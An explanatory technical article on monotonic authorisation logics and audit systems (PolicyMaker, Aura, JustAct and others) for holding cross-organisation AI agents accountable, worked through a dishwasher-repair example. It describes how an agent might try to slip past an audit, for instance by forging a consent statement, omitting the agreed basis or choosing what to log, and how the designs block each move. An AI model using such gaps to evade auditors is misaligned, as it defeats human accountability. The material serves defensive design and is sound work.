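# Monotonic justification of permitted actions and the auditing of AI agents across organisations

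## What does it mean for a permission to be monotonic?

Authorisation logics are formal languages for writing rules about who may do what and proving that a particular action is permitted under those rules. Computer scientists have worked on them since the early 1990s, mostly to control access to files, machines and rooms. In some of these logics, new information can add permissions but cannot remove one that has already been proved. Logicians call this kind of reasoning monotonic. The property matters most to people who check actions long after they happened, often with only part of the record.

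Suppose company A repairs dishwashers sold by company B. When a customer reports a fault, company A's AI agent (a program built around a language model that plans steps and calls other software) asks company B's agent for the customer's record. Company B's agent sends it. Six months later the customer complains, and a reviewer has to work out whether the rules allowed company A's agent to read that record.

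Company A's agent is the actor, and reading the record is the action. The policy is the set of rules from which anyone can compute whether the action was permitted. A service manager gave the job to a planning agent, which gave part of it to the actor. Passing on authority in this way is called delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action of an agent to a human, check it against what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. The paper found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

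The reviewer is doing an audit, which differs from what company B could have done on the day. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025), a framework for agents that act under the policies of several organisations, contrasts automated monitors, which stop a prohibited action just in time, with auditors, who hold the actor accountable later. A monitor has to decide at once with whatever information it has. It can refuse when in doubt, and there is good reason to lean that way. *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) points out that data is hard to take back once it has been released. The auditor can spend weeks collecting documents from both companies, but cannot undo the disclosure and may be working from a policy that company B has since rewritten. Documents also turn up late, and if each new one could reverse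 the verdict, the audit would never be finished.

### Facts, rules and derivations

Datalog, a small logic programming language from the 1970s, is enough to make this precise. Call company A's agent "scout". Three lines cover the case:

```
agent_of(scout, company_a).
consents(customer_123, company_a).
may_read(Agent, Customer) :- agent_of(Agent, Company), consents(Customer, Company).
```

The top two lines state the facts that scout is an agent of company A and that customer 123 consents to company A seeing the record. The last line is a rule, in which ":-" means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and words starting with a capital letter are variables. Under this rule, an agent may read a customer's record if the agent belongs to some company and the customer consents to that same company seeing it.

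A Datalog engine starts from the facts and looks for rules whose conditions they meet. Here the rule fits when Agent is scout, Company is company_a and Customer is customer_123, so the engine adds may_read(scout, customer_123) to its list of truths. It then repeats the search, finds nothing new and stops. Anything not on the list counts as false. Esterhuyse and colleagues value this procedure for two reasons. First, every truth comes with a proof tree that a person can read and check. In this case, the permission is the root and the two facts are the leaves. Second, the same program always gives the same answers, so two companies that agree on a few lines of Datalog also agree on everything that follows from them.

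Now write P ⊢ f for "the fact f is derivable from the program P". Reasoning is monotonic when, for all programs P and Q and every fact f:

**if P ⊆ Q and P ⊢ f, then Q ⊢ f.**

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls the same condition Monotony: whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains it. Datalog as described so far meets this condition. A derivation of f from P uses a finite number of lines of P, all of which are also in Q, so the same derivation works in Q. The extra lines in Q cannot block it, because no rule depends on something being absent.

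Monotonicity guarantees that new facts can't remove a permission, but they can still add one. If the reviewer is missing the line about consent, the program won't derive permission until the line is found. An auditor with half the file can therefore safely report that an action is "permitted" if the program derives that result. A finding of "prohibited" from the same half is much weaker, because it means only that nobody has yet proved the action is permitted.

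### What one "not" does

Many dialects of Datalog let a rule depend on the falsity of a fact. Esterhuyse and colleagues give a one-line example:

```
sun :- not clouds.
```

Nothing in this program makes "clouds" true, so the engine counts it as false, and "sun" follows. If the line "clouds." is added, "sun" no longer follows. "Sun" is therefore derivable from the original program but not from the larger one that contains it, which violates the definition. This happens because "not" here means "not derivable from the lines in hand", so a rule that contains it treats missing information as evidence.

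People reason like this all the time, and sensibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stock case is Tweety: told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that she flies, and we drop the inference on hearing that she is a penguin. Policies are full of the same pattern, because policies have exceptions. Suppose that company B adds "not objected(Customer)" to its rule. Scout's permission now stands until the reviewer finds an old email in which the customer objected, and then it falls, although the only thing that has changed since yesterday is the reviewer's pile of documents. (JustAct does admit exceptions in its policies and still obtains lasting verdicts, by limiting what each verdict depends on.)

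New evidence may be a fact or a rule, and a policy language may preserve permissions when one is added but not the other. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi show this with a policy that denies doctors access to a log and permits everyone else. A request that leaves out the requester's role succeeds, but it fails if it includes the fact that the requester is a doctor. They call a language "safe" when adding facts to a request can never remove a permission. Requests in an unsafe language must be complete as well as true, while in a safe language it is enough that they are true. They reserve "monotonic" for the effect of extra rules. In the same example, adding the rule about doctors removes access that a doctor would have had without it.

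A permission is monotonic in evidence, in the sense an auditor needs, only if neither an added fact nor an added rule can remove it. Both conditions matter because, in a dispute between companies, a document produced later may add either one. A core of XACML, a standard policy language, meets neither condition. A language based on first-order logic meets the condition for facts but not the one for rules, since adding "students may not read the log" to "students may read the log" replaces the permission with an error.

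*PTaCL* (2011), a paper on a policy language of the same name, proves that, for a restricted class of policies, if a request with some attributes left out is permitted, the complete request would be permitted too. It concludes that an attacker gains nothing by hiding attributes. The result requires a cautious decision rule, under which a request succeeds only when "permit" is the sole possible outcome. Where the result holds, an agent that chooses which documents to attach to its request has no motive to leave out documents that weaken its case.

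### Three properties with one name

Writers on access control use "monotonic" for two other properties as well, one about time and one about delegation.

Monotonicity over time means that a verdict never reverses. But a certificate that was valid on Monday may be invalid on Tuesday because its issuer has withdrawn it. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, treat this "temporal nonmonotonicity" as one of three poorly understood aspects that have made revocation schemes costly and confusing. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) examines software in which each device keeps its own copy of the data and may receive changes late. As long as the verified algorithm only grants capabilities, they accumulate and earlier judgements stand, but once it allows revocation, news of a withdrawal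 can change whether an earlier event counts as authorised.

A permission is non-refutable if no later statement or policy change can reverse the verdict of "permitted". Scout may well lose access next week, but this need not matter to anyone reviewing last March unless the change also turns last March's "permitted" into "prohibited". Dates help to distinguish losing access from reversing a verdict. The logic in *Stateful Authorization Logic* has an operator, s @ [u1, u2], which means that s holds from time u1 to time u2 and implies nothing about times outside that interval. "Scout may read the record, from 1 March to 30 June" can therefore remain true in December, when Scout may no longer read anything.

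The property about delegation is attenuation: authority may shrink but never grow as it passes from agent to agent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, calls a delegation "authority-monotone" when the child's grant stays inside the parent's on four counts:

- permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)
- scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent)
- budget(child) ≤ what remains of the parent's budget
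- expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

If a parent delegates to several children at once, their combined budgets must not exceed what remains of the parent's own. Scopes are compared by meaning. For example, "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", but somebody has to define that ordering before a machine can check it.

None of these properties implies another. Three small systems, each with exactly one of them, are enough to show it.

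Adding the rule "may_read(Friend, Customer) :- vouches_for(Agent, Friend, Customer)" to the dishwasher program leaves it monotonic in evidence, because it still contains no "not". But an agent with no access of its own can now give access to others by vouching for them, so authority grows along the chain. A verdict can also disappear later. If company B deletes the vouching line from its database after a month, the same query about the same reading returns no result, because monotonicity guarantees only that adding lines won't remove a verdict.

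Next, suppose company B decides each request once, under a rule containing "not objected(Customer)", and enters the result in a register that both companies treat as final. The verdicts last only because of this agreement. They are not monotonic in evidence, since a customer's objection in the file that day would have turned a permission into a refusal. The arrangement also doesn't stop an agent from passing on more authority than it holds.

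*AgentCap* (2026), a design in which agents carry signed permits called capability tokens, provides only attenuation. An agent may pass on a narrower token, and the system treats a request for a wider one as malformed. Before each use, the verifier walks the chain from the last token back to the first. It checks the signature, attenuation and revocation status of every link, and never relies on a stored result from an earlier check. A single new message revoking one link therefore ends the authority of everyone further down, so adding evidence can remove permission. A reviewer who reran the check six months later against the current list of revocations could get "invalid" for a call that passed when it was made.

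*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, also treats the cryptography that stops permissions from expanding and the machinery that tracks withdrawn grants as separate. So when Surapani and colleagues describe a well-formed delegation graph as "monotonically attenuating", the reviewer of the dishwasher case learns that scout held no more authority than the service manager gave out, but not whether a verdict about scout will stand next year.

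### Who said so

The three-line program leaves out where its facts come from. Company B has no first-hand knowledge of which programs work for company A, and company A cannot consent on a customer's behalf. Authorisation logics record the source with an operator, "A says p", meaning that A has stated p or stands behind it. Company B's rule then becomes:

```
company_b says may_read(Agent, Customer) if
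    company_a says agent_of(Agent, company_a) and
    Customer says consents(Customer, company_a).
```

Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Distributed Authorization* explains the operator with the office doors at Carnegie Mellon University. An administrator could try to track which of about a hundred graduate students may enter which laboratory, but would soon fall behind as students arrive, change supervisors and graduate. It is easier for the administrator to state one rule, that a room owner's students may open the room, and let each professor state who their students are.

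"A says s" establishes s only if A is trusted on that subject. Otherwise, people could create facts by announcing them, and two people who contradicted each other would make the whole system inconsistent. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1992) write this trust as "A controls s", meaning "if A says s, then s". Company B might trust company A to say who A's agents are, but leave statements about consent to the customers. The "says" operator suits monotonic reasoning well because statements accumulate. If company A said in March that scout works for it and says in June that scout no longer does, it remains true that A made the March statement.

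The logic assumes that A made the statement. In practice, a digital signature usually provides this assurance. A computes the signature from the message with a secret key, others can check it, and nobody without the key has a realistic chance of forging it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. A reviewer who has the hash from March can therefore check whether today's consent form is the same document, but not whether the customer understood it.

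Even with signed statements, putting every company's rules into one shared ledger and evaluating that fails, and Esterhuyse and colleagues use a medical example to explain why. Suppose a rule obliges Dan, who processes data, to show that Pam consented to the use of a file called cancer_patient_55.csv. Anyone who reads the rule learns something about Pam's health, even without opening the file. A ledger that every agent copies would spread that information to all of them. The ledger would also never be up to date in a system where laws change by the week, users join by the day and descriptions of data change by the second.

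Each party therefore sees only part of the policy, which makes a condition containing "not" hard to check. To confirm a permission that depends on the absence of an objection, the reviewer would have to know that no rulebook contains one, including the rulebooks that nobody will show them. If the permission is monotonic in evidence, the reviewer needs only the statements that prove it, and the rest can stay private. Somebody still has to gather those statements, and the natural candidate is the party that wants to act. At Carnegie Mellon, for example, the phone of the person outside a door assembles the proof, and the lock only checks it.

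## How did earlier systems use logged proofs to audit actions?

In the 1990s, computer scientists designed the scheme behind Carnegie Mellon's doors, in which the requester assembles a proof and the lock only checks it. They intended it for decisions made on the spot. But proofs can also be stored, and in the 2000s two research groups built audit systems based on them.

### The requester brings the proof

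In *Decentralized Trust Management*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) criticised conventional certificates, which tie a cryptographic key to a person's name. A supplier can use such a certificate to check who signed a purchase order, but needs to know whether that key may sign for that amount. To find out, each application had to look the name up in its own table, and a mistake in the table could be as dangerous as a mistake in the certificate. In PolicyMaker, their "trust management" system, credentials instead tie keys directly to filters, which are small programs that accept or reject descriptions of actions.

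In one PolicyMaker example, the local policy trusts a company's security office to issue credentials in the company's name. The office signs a credential that lets any three directors jointly approve orders of up to $1,000,000, and the personnel department certifies the keys of Jack, Joan, Matt and Alice. Jack, Joan and Matt then sign an order for $800,000. PolicyMaker looks for a chain of credentials from the local policy to those three keys, and approves the order if every filter along the chain accepts it.

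Here the requester supplies the credentials, but the checker still has to find the chain. *Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) moved that search to the requester too. It used higher-order logic, in which rules can generalise over properties as well as individuals. This logic is expressive enough to reproduce several existing certificate frameworks within one system, but it has no decision procedure, so no algorithm can determine for every request whether a proof exists. Requesters therefore have to submit a proof with each request. Checking the proof is still simple, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a known rule.

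### Why designers left out "not"

Blaze and colleagues wrote that "trust is monotonic", meaning that each policy statement or credential can only add to what others may do. If a requester forgets a credential, or the server that holds it is down, the system may wrongly refuse a request but will never wrongly grant one. The person refused also has a reason to find the missing document. If the policy language allowed "not", losing a statement that forbade an action could lead to a wrongful grant, and whoever benefited would have no reason to look for the missing statement.

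This protection covers missing credentials, but not forged or withdrawn ones. PolicyMaker relies on the application to verify signatures and remove revoked certificates before submitting the rest. Blaze and colleagues also describe a way to handle revocation inside the policy, where a credential can require a second signature from a revocation service that frequently issues new confirmations for keys that are still valid. If the confirmation is missing, the request fails, so the policy doesn't need to use negation.

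Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum (2003), in *Delegation Logic*, wanted a language whose credentials had a clear meaning of their own. PolicyMaker's filters could be arbitrary programs, while its successor KeyNote could not express a rule as ordinary as "any student gets a discount". Their language extends Datalog with an issuer for every fact and a construct for delegation. A hospital HM could write:

```
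HM says access(fileA, ?X) if HM says isPhysician(?X).
HM delegates isPhysician(?X)^1 to ?Y if HM says isHospital(?Y).
```

Question marks indicate variables. The first line lets anyone HM regards as a physician open file A. Under the second, HM trusts any hospital to identify physicians. If HM says that HA is a hospital, and HA says that PA is a physician, then PA may open the file. The "^1" sets the depth of the delegation to 1, so HA cannot pass on the right to identify physicians. A depth of 2 would allow one further step. The designers of SPKI, a rival system, had rejected numerical depths because nobody can predict how many steps people will need. Li and colleagues reply that this depends on the application, and that a depth of 2 serves a user who needs a temporary key for a laptop better than unlimited delegation does.

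This version of the language has no negation, but the answer to a question about delegation can still change from yes to no when a fact is added. Suppose A has three friends, B, C and D, and has agreed to believe any two of them who say the same thing. The statement "A believes any two of its friends" is then true, but it becomes false if E is added as a friend, because A never agreed to believe B and E. The phrase "any two of its friends" depends on the complete list of friends, so it has the effect of a negation. The language doesn't allow such questions in rules or queries, mainly because of the computation needed to answer them.

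The same three researchers also built a version with negation. In *A Nonmonotonic Delegation Logic with Prioritized Conflict Handling*, they concede that many security policies are easiest to write with negation, for example "grant access if there is no known revocation". This version allows explicit prohibitions and lets one rule override another. If a permission and a prohibition conflict and neither has priority, the logic derives neither of them.

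Combining these features with delegation caused a problem. Suppose Alice accepts Bob's word on some claim and lets him delegate one step further, and Bob delegates to Carl. Carl asserts the claim, while Bob denies it and ranks his own denial above his delegation to Carl. Alice should believe Carl according to the chain of delegations, but his claim was supposed to reach her through Bob, who rejected it. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by banning all questions about who delegates to whom. Their 2003 paper adds the familiar objection that policies with negation often need complete information.

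### Access first, judgement later

*An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that grants every request and requires justification only afterwards. It is meant for cases such as personal data that one party has handed to another, where the sender does not control the recipient's machines and there may be no component that both trust at the moment of access. The auditor can be any authority, including a group of ordinary agents, and the audit becomes more accurate as the auditor observes more.

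Three functions describe how each action enters an audit. The observability function gives the agents who can see the action. The proof-obligation function gives the permission that an agent must prove to justify it, if any. The conclusion function gives what an agent may infer from having seen it. For the two built-in actions, they work as follows:

| | Alice creates data d | Alice sends policy φ to Bob |
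|---|---|---|
| Who observes it | Alice | Alice and Bob |
| What Alice must prove | Nothing | "Alice says φ to Bob" |
| Who may infer what | Alice infers that she owns d | Bob infers "Alice says φ to Bob" |

The formula "Alice says φ to Bob" means different things to the two of them. For Alice it is the permission to send φ, which she must be able to justify. For Bob it is a reason to rely on φ and leave the responsibility with Alice. An agent that owns data can create any policy about it. Others can only pass on policies they are entitled to send, or refined versions of them, for example with an extra condition. (The refinement rule as first written is too loose, as Cederquist and colleagues admit, and they tighten it in the version they wrote for a proof checker.)

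In the dishwasher case, scout could justify reading the record by citing a message from the planning agent that contained the permission. The auditor would then ask the planning agent what entitled it to send that message. The logic doesn't cover whether scout was wise to believe the message. Cederquist and colleagues leave such judgements to a separate system for managing trust. In their example, Bob would accept an instruction to fire Charlie if it came from his boss, but not if it came from a co-worker.

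An agent can choose whether to log an action it observes. Each entry has three parts:

**⟨action, conditions, obligations⟩**

The conditions are facts that the environment certifies as true at the time of the action. For example, someone might check Alice's driving licence to certify that she is over 21. The obligations are other actions that the agent has already performed or promises to perform.

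### Buying a beer

The paper's running example is a policy under which people aged 21 or over may drink alcohol if they pay $10:

```
∀x. ( !paid(x, $10) → ∀y. ( age21(x) ∧ alc(y) → drink(x, y) ) )
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then". The exclamation mark means each use of the permission needs its own payment. A question mark in its place would let one payment cover any number of drinks, like an entrance fee.

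Alice pays, drinks a beer and logs both actions:

```
⟨ paid_0(alice, $10),    { },                         { } ⟩
⟨ drunk_1(alice, beer),  { age21(alice), alc(beer) }, { !paid_0(alice, $10) } ⟩
```

Later, an auditor asks Alice to account for the beer. The proof-obligation function requires a proof of drink(alice, beer). Alice substitutes herself for x in the policy and uses the payment to satisfy the first requirement. She then substitutes the beer for y and uses the two certified conditions to derive the permission. The example doesn't show how Alice got the policy. In a complete audit, she would also have to cite the message that contained it.

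The auditor applies three tests:

- If the action needs a justification, the agent must provide a proof that uses only the conditions and obligations in that log entry.
- If the deadline for an obligation has passed, the agent's log must show that the agent fulfilled it.
- Any action cited in the proof must really have happened, and the agent must have been able to observe it.

Alice passes the audit. If she had drunk two beers on one payment, she would fail for the second. She would also fail if she had drunk a beer without logging it and the auditor heard about it from someone else. The auditor treats an unlogged action as an entry with no conditions or obligations, so Alice could not rely on her age or her payment, even if both were valid.

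The entry also records the circumstances of the action. Cederquist and colleagues mention a permission that holds only between 4 and 4:30 p.m. on a particular day. An agent that acted in that window and logged the certified time can still prove years later that it had permission. But if the permission depends on a promise, a favourable verdict may be provisional until every deadline in the entry has passed. For example, if the bar gives Alice a day to pay and she doesn't, she passes an audit that evening but fails one two days later.

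### Why the audit ends, and who always passes

In a full audit, the auditor lists every action they have evidence for and checks them one at a time, starting with the latest. If a proof cites an action that isn't on the list, the auditor adds it. Cederquist and colleagues conclude that the list must eventually become empty, because each round removes one action and only finitely many took place.

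The paper's argument assumes that an action never returns to the list after the auditor has examined it. The definition doesn't ensure this, because it only stops the auditor from adding actions that are already on the list awaiting examination. For example, with the paper's optional broadcast action, the sender may infer from having broadcast a policy the same permission that the broadcast required, so the broadcast could return to the list repeatedly as its own justification. An auditor can prevent this by accepting only earlier actions as support.

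To audit several agents, the auditor starts with a set of suspects and adds agents who are accountable for actions cited in the proofs. The model fixes each agent's proofs beforehand, so agents can't change them after learning who else is under audit. The order in which agents are audited therefore doesn't affect the result.

An agent that wants to be sure of passing an audit can also follow an "honest strategy". Before acting, it checks that it can derive the permission it needs, then fulfils any obligations and logs that it has done so. Alice, for example, pays before she drinks, so no deadline remains that could undo her permission. If the proof depends on a condition or an obligation, the agent also logs the action. Cederquist and colleagues state that an agent following this strategy passes every audit, whatever evidence the auditor has collected.

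This guarantee depends on secure logs, reliable certificates from the environment and messages that their senders cannot later deny. The paper assumes all of these. Its software, written for the proof checker Twelf, checks proofs but doesn't implement the messages or the logs.

The policy language has no negation or disjunction ("or"), so an agent never has to prove that something is absent. Revocation remains unsolved. Cederquist and colleagues considered adding a flag to each policy to show whether its issuer had withdrawn it, but thought it unrealistic to check a flag on another agent's system.

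### Aura logs the proof before the action

Three years later, Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, brought the lock back and made it keep the proofs. In their design, Aura, a small trusted program called the kernel controls access to a resource such as a file system. The rest of the software, the application, can reach the resource only through the kernel. Each operation proceeds as follows:

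1. The application sends the kernel an input and a proof that the kernel permits the operation on that input.
2. The kernel adds the proof to the log.
3. The kernel runs the operation and obtains a result.
4. The kernel signs a receipt stating that it ran the operation on that input and got that result, and logs the receipt.
5. The kernel returns the result and the receipt to the application.

The programming language Aura rejects a call to open a file if the call lacks a proof of permission to open that file, just as typed languages reject a program that passes a word to a function that takes a number. If somebody might run an application without checking its types, the kernel can check each proof when it receives the call.

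An auditor has to trust the kernel and the proof checker, and to assume that nobody can forge a signature. The auditor doesn't have to trust the application, which can't make an invalid proof valid even if it is badly written or malicious. The application does the difficult work of finding proofs, which keeps the trusted part small. The auditor can inspect the policy rules, but nothing guarantees that they match what the organisation wanted.

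Aura also avoids a weakness of the 2005 system, which lets agents choose what to log. Vaughan and colleagues point out that an audit of that system seems to need an authority that can observe some actions independently, to give the audit a starting point. Aura's kernel logs every operation that passes through it, but this works only where such a kernel controls access to the resource. Cederquist and colleagues designed their logic for places where nobody can install one.

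### What a stored proof reveals

A logged proof can contain material that played no part in the result. In an example from Vaughan and colleagues, anyone may send a text to a remote service if they sign it. The logged proof for sending "ab" includes B's signature on "ab" but also C's signature on "cd", so an auditor might wonder whether both B and C are responsible.

Aura has rules for simplifying proofs, which in this case remove a step that introduces C's signature but never uses it. Only B's signature remains, so B is accountable for the call. C's unused signature may still interest the auditor, since it could mean that the application is malfunctioning or that C signed something it shouldn't have.

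Vaughan and colleagues prove that simplification always ends and that the order of the steps doesn't affect the final form. Two auditors who simplify the same proof will therefore find the same signatures. But the application might have been able to prove the same permission with different signatures, so the result doesn't establish that the call would have been impossible without B.

Stored proofs can also expose mistakes in the policy. In the paper's file system, a user may open a file if its owner allows it, and further rules combine or weaken permissions. An administrator might mistakenly add a rule that lets anyone who may read and append to a file also read and write it freely. Appending only adds text at the end, while writing can change what is already there, so a user could exploit the rule to alter a file and still have a valid proof. But the proof would contain the faulty rule,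 so the administrator could find every use of it in the log. The log can't undo the damage or expose the rule before someone uses it.

Another rule, which lets anyone who may overwrite a file also append to it, is harder to judge. It is convenient for resuming an interrupted write, but wrong if some owners want to allow overwriting without appending. Vaughan and colleagues suggest the log could help an administrator decide, especially if it includes the proofs that the kernel rejected.

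### Large proofs and temporary authority

Long chains of delegation make long proofs, and in 2008 Vaughan and colleagues did not yet know how large proofs would become in practice. Proof size depends largely on how the system stores signatures. A signature stored with the text it covers is easy to read but takes up space. It is much smaller without the text, but then nobody can recover the text from it. An auditor who already has the text can check the proof efficiently either way.

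A third method is to keep all signatures in one table and put only their positions in the proofs. Everyone must trust whoever maintains the table. In a small system that could be the kernel, but Vaughan and colleagues expect such a party to be hard to find when different organisations run their own kernels.

Authority that expires is harder to handle. In the simplest approach, the logic stays the same and the kernel checks the dates on all signatures before it logs a proof. The kernel can then reject an otherwise valid proof because a signature has expired, and programmers cannot reason about this within the language. Vaughan and colleagues also consider building time intervals into the logic, but they leave open how best to represent time and revocation. *AURA* (2008) presents the full programming language and a prototype, with machine-checked proofs that the type system is sound and that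 type-checking always reaches an answer.

### Proving in advance that the log will be enough

Aura has to carry complete proofs while the program runs. In *Reliable Evidence*, Guts, Fournet and Zappa Nardelli (2009) looked for a way to keep only selected data and still be sure it would convince an auditor.

In one example, Alice signs an email and sends it to Bob, who checks the signature. If Bob keeps both the text and the signature, he can later prove to anyone that Alice wrote the message, but he may not be able to if he keeps only the signature.

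Suppose instead that Alice signs a fresh secret key, encrypts it so that only Bob can read it, and uses that key to encrypt the text. Bob can still be sure that the message came from her. But he can't prove it to an auditor or anyone else, even if he logs everything he has, because he has the same secret key and could have encrypted the text himself.

Guts and colleagues model the auditor as a "judge", a short public procedure that takes a claim and some evidence and answers true or false. All parties accept the procedure beforehand. A program is auditable for a claim if it meets two conditions, whatever an attacker does:

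- **Correctness:** if the judge answers true, the claim is true.
- **Completeness:** whenever the program reaches the point at which it is supposed to have evidence, the judge would answer true on that evidence.

Both conditions are necessary. A judge that always returns false is correct, since it never accepts a false claim, but no evidence could make it accept a true one.

To test a program, the programmer marks where the evidence should be ready and adds logical formulas to the types of the functions. The F7 type-checker then verifies both conditions before the program runs. The programmer must show separately that the judge always finishes, which is usually easy because most judges perform a fixed series of checks.

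Guts and colleagues tried this on a game in which players choose their moves in secret. Each player first signs a hash of the move combined with a random value, and reveals the move and the value only after the server has signed the full list of hashes. The winner keeps the moves, the random values and the signatures. The judge checks that every signature is valid, every hash matches its move and the claimed winner made the winning move. Type-checking the program established that a winner can always prove the victory, even if the server and all the other players conspire. The program is about 700 lines long, including its declarations, and the check took 18 seconds.

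If an attacker steals Alice's key, the model counts every possible message as one that Alice sent, so the judge is still "correct" when it accepts a message she never saw. In a real dispute, the evidence would then show only that somebody with her key had signed. Guts and colleagues say that the program should log the evidence safely so that it survives until the dispute, but their type-checker does not enforce this.

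## How does JustAct decide that an action is permitted, and which verdicts last?

The Aura kernel and the audit logic of Cederquist and colleagues both store the evidence behind an action, but neither handles rules that change while agents are working well. JustAct is designed for such changes. It distinguishes policy messages that any agent can issue at any time from the few that all agents must accept together, and most of its guarantees depend on that distinction.

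Esterhuyse and colleagues introduced the framework in a 2024 conference paper, where they promised justifications that future auditors would accept. They have since changed several definitions. In the current version, they define a permitted action by three tests and prove how the results can change as the system runs. They claim in the abstract that if an action is found to be permitted now, that decision "cannot be refuted later", whatever statements agents add and however they update the agreements. The theorems support this claim only if "permitted" means permitted at the time of the action.

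### Messages, statements and agreements

A JustAct message consists of an author and a policy, which is a list of rules. Three messages are enough for the dishwasher case:

```
g1, by a consortium of both companies:
    error if Agent reads Customer and not Customer says consent.
    error if Sayer says (Other says Fact).
```

s1, by customer_123:
    consent.

s2, by scout:
    scout reads customer_123.
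```

This is close to the notation of Slick, the current version's policy language, which uses "if" instead of Datalog's ":-". A policy that makes the fact "error" true is invalid, so under g1 a policy is invalid if an agent reads the record of a customer who hasn't consented.

JustAct adds the authors' names itself. When it extracts the policy from s1, it keeps "consent" and adds "customer_123 says consent". If Scout tried to forge the consent by writing "customer_123 says consent" in its own message, the extracted policy would also contain "scout says (customer_123 says consent)", and the last rule of g1 treats any such nesting as an error. This protection comes from the agreement, so companies that left the rule out would not have it. Esterhuyse and colleagues put a similar rule at the top of the agreement in their hospital case study.

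Anyone can imagine a message in which customer 123 consents, so JustAct separates possible messages from statements, the messages their authors have issued. Once made, a statement stays on record. Agents may delete their copies to save storage, but this changes only what they can show others. In practice, authors sign their statements, so anyone who still has a copy can prove who made it. It is much harder to prove that an author never stated something.

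An agreement is a message that all agents currently accept as a ground for action. Agents can replace agreements, but all agents must know the current list, so each change requires them to synchronise. Esterhuyse and colleagues expect a committee to design agreements carefully and revise them rarely. Statements contain most of the policy, and can spread slowly and only to the agents that need them.

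An action is a record with three parts: the actor, one message that serves as the basis, and any extra messages that the actor chooses. Scout's reading of the record is

**a = (scout, g1, [s1, s2])**

The payload consists of the basis, the extra messages and a short message naming the actor. JustAct adds this last message automatically, and it lets other agents write rules about who acts. For example, if an author includes "error if actor dan" in a statement, Dan can never use that statement in a permitted action. The payload also determines the action's effects. Here the extracted policy makes "scout reads customer_123" true, so anyone with the payload can tell which record the action lets scout read.

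A configuration is a snapshot of the whole system. It contains the actions agents have taken, the messages authors have stated and the current agreements. No single agent needs to know all of it.

### The three tests

An action a is permitted in a configuration c if it passes three tests:

**permitted(c, a) = valid(a) and sourced(c, a) and based(c, a)**

- **valid(a):** the policy extracted from the payload does not make "error" true.
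- **sourced(c, a):** every message in the payload is a statement in c.
- **based(c, a):** the payload contains the basis, and the basis is an agreement in c.

Scout's action is valid because the payload contains the customer's consent. If scout left out s1, the policy would make "error" true, and no later statement could make that action valid. Scout would have to assemble a new action with a different payload.

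The sourcing test stops scout from inventing the consent. A message with customer 123 as its author and "consent" as its content is a possible message even if the customer never issued it, and a payload that includes it is still valid. Customers therefore keep control by withholding statements.

Without the basing test, scout could use a different trick, leaving out g1 and sending only s2, which contains no rule about consent and therefore causes no error. Actors choose what to put in their payloads, and the basis is the only part where they must include rules that everybody has accepted.

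Whether an action is permitted depends on the agreement in force, as an example from the January 2025 version by Esterhuyse and colleagues shows. Two agents, Amy and Bob, first agree on a single rule, that there is an error unless Amy confirms. Bob wants to delete a dataset, but his own statement that he deletes it is not enough, because the agreement then produces an error. Amy could help him by stating that she confirms if she trusts someone, and that she trusts Bob. Bob can't state these things for her, because in that version a message is invalid if it asserts something that only another agent may assert. Amy and Bob later replace the agreement with an empty one, and Bob is then permitted to delete the dataset using only his own statement, which he does.

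None of this prevents a prohibited action. In the prototype, an agent can take any action if it holds the messages in the payload, and the log shows later whether the action was permitted. When the agent then asks for data, the system checks that the agent has taken the action and that reading the data is one of the action's effects, but not that the action was permitted. Esterhuyse and colleagues leave enforcement to whoever builds a real system.

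### What lasts as the system changes

To prove that a verdict lasts, one has to say which changes the system may undergo. JustAct does this with the idea of a growing configuration. A later configuration c′ has grown from c if it still contains every statement and every action in c:

**growing(c, c′) = for every message m, if stated(c, m) then stated(c′, m); and for every action a, if enacted(c, a) then enacted(c′, a)**

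(The paper calls an action "enacted" once its actor has taken it.) The definition doesn't mention agreements, so they may change in any way. The prototype allows only three kinds of change to a configuration: an author makes a statement, an actor takes an action, or the agents replace the list of agreements. Each preserves all earlier statements and actions, so every later configuration has grown from every earlier one.

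The validity test gives the same result in every configuration, because the payload is part of the action and fixed functions extract and evaluate the payload's policy.

Whether an action is sourced depends on the configuration, but a sourced action stays sourced. If action a is sourced in c, then every message in its payload is a statement in c. Since c′ keeps all the statements in c, a is sourced in c′ too.

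An action can stop being based even as its configuration grows. Suppose g1 is the only agreement in c, and the agents replace it with g2 and do nothing else. The new configuration has grown from c, because no statement or action has disappeared, but a is no longer based.

Put together, these results show when a permission survives. In symbols, with "⇒" for "implies" and the theorem numbers from the current version:

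| Result | Theorem |
|---|---|
| growing(c, c′) and sourced(c, a) ⇒ sourced(c′, a) | 3.15 |
| growing(c, c′) and based(c, a) do not always imply based(c′, a) | 3.19 |
| growing(c, c′) and permitted(c, a) and based(c′, a) ⇒ permitted(c′, a) | 3.20 |

Theorem 3.20 holds because a passes all three tests in c′. If a is permitted in c, it is valid and sourced there. It stays valid, and by Theorem 3.15 it also stays sourced. Theorem 3.20 itself assumes that a is based in c′.

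Once an action has been permitted, its result therefore depends only on whether its basis is still an agreement. If the agents remove g1, action a fails. If they later restore g1, a passes again. If they add g2 and keep g1, a still passes, because an action needs only one basis and scout has chosen g1. Companies that want stricter rules must therefore remove the old agreement as well as adopt the new one, or actors can continue to use whichever suits them.

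As long as the agreements are fixed, permission is monotonic in the statements on record, but not in the messages inside a payload. Adding a message to the payload makes a different action, which could contain an error. JustAct can allow "not" in its policies because the actor fixes the payload before anyone evaluates it.

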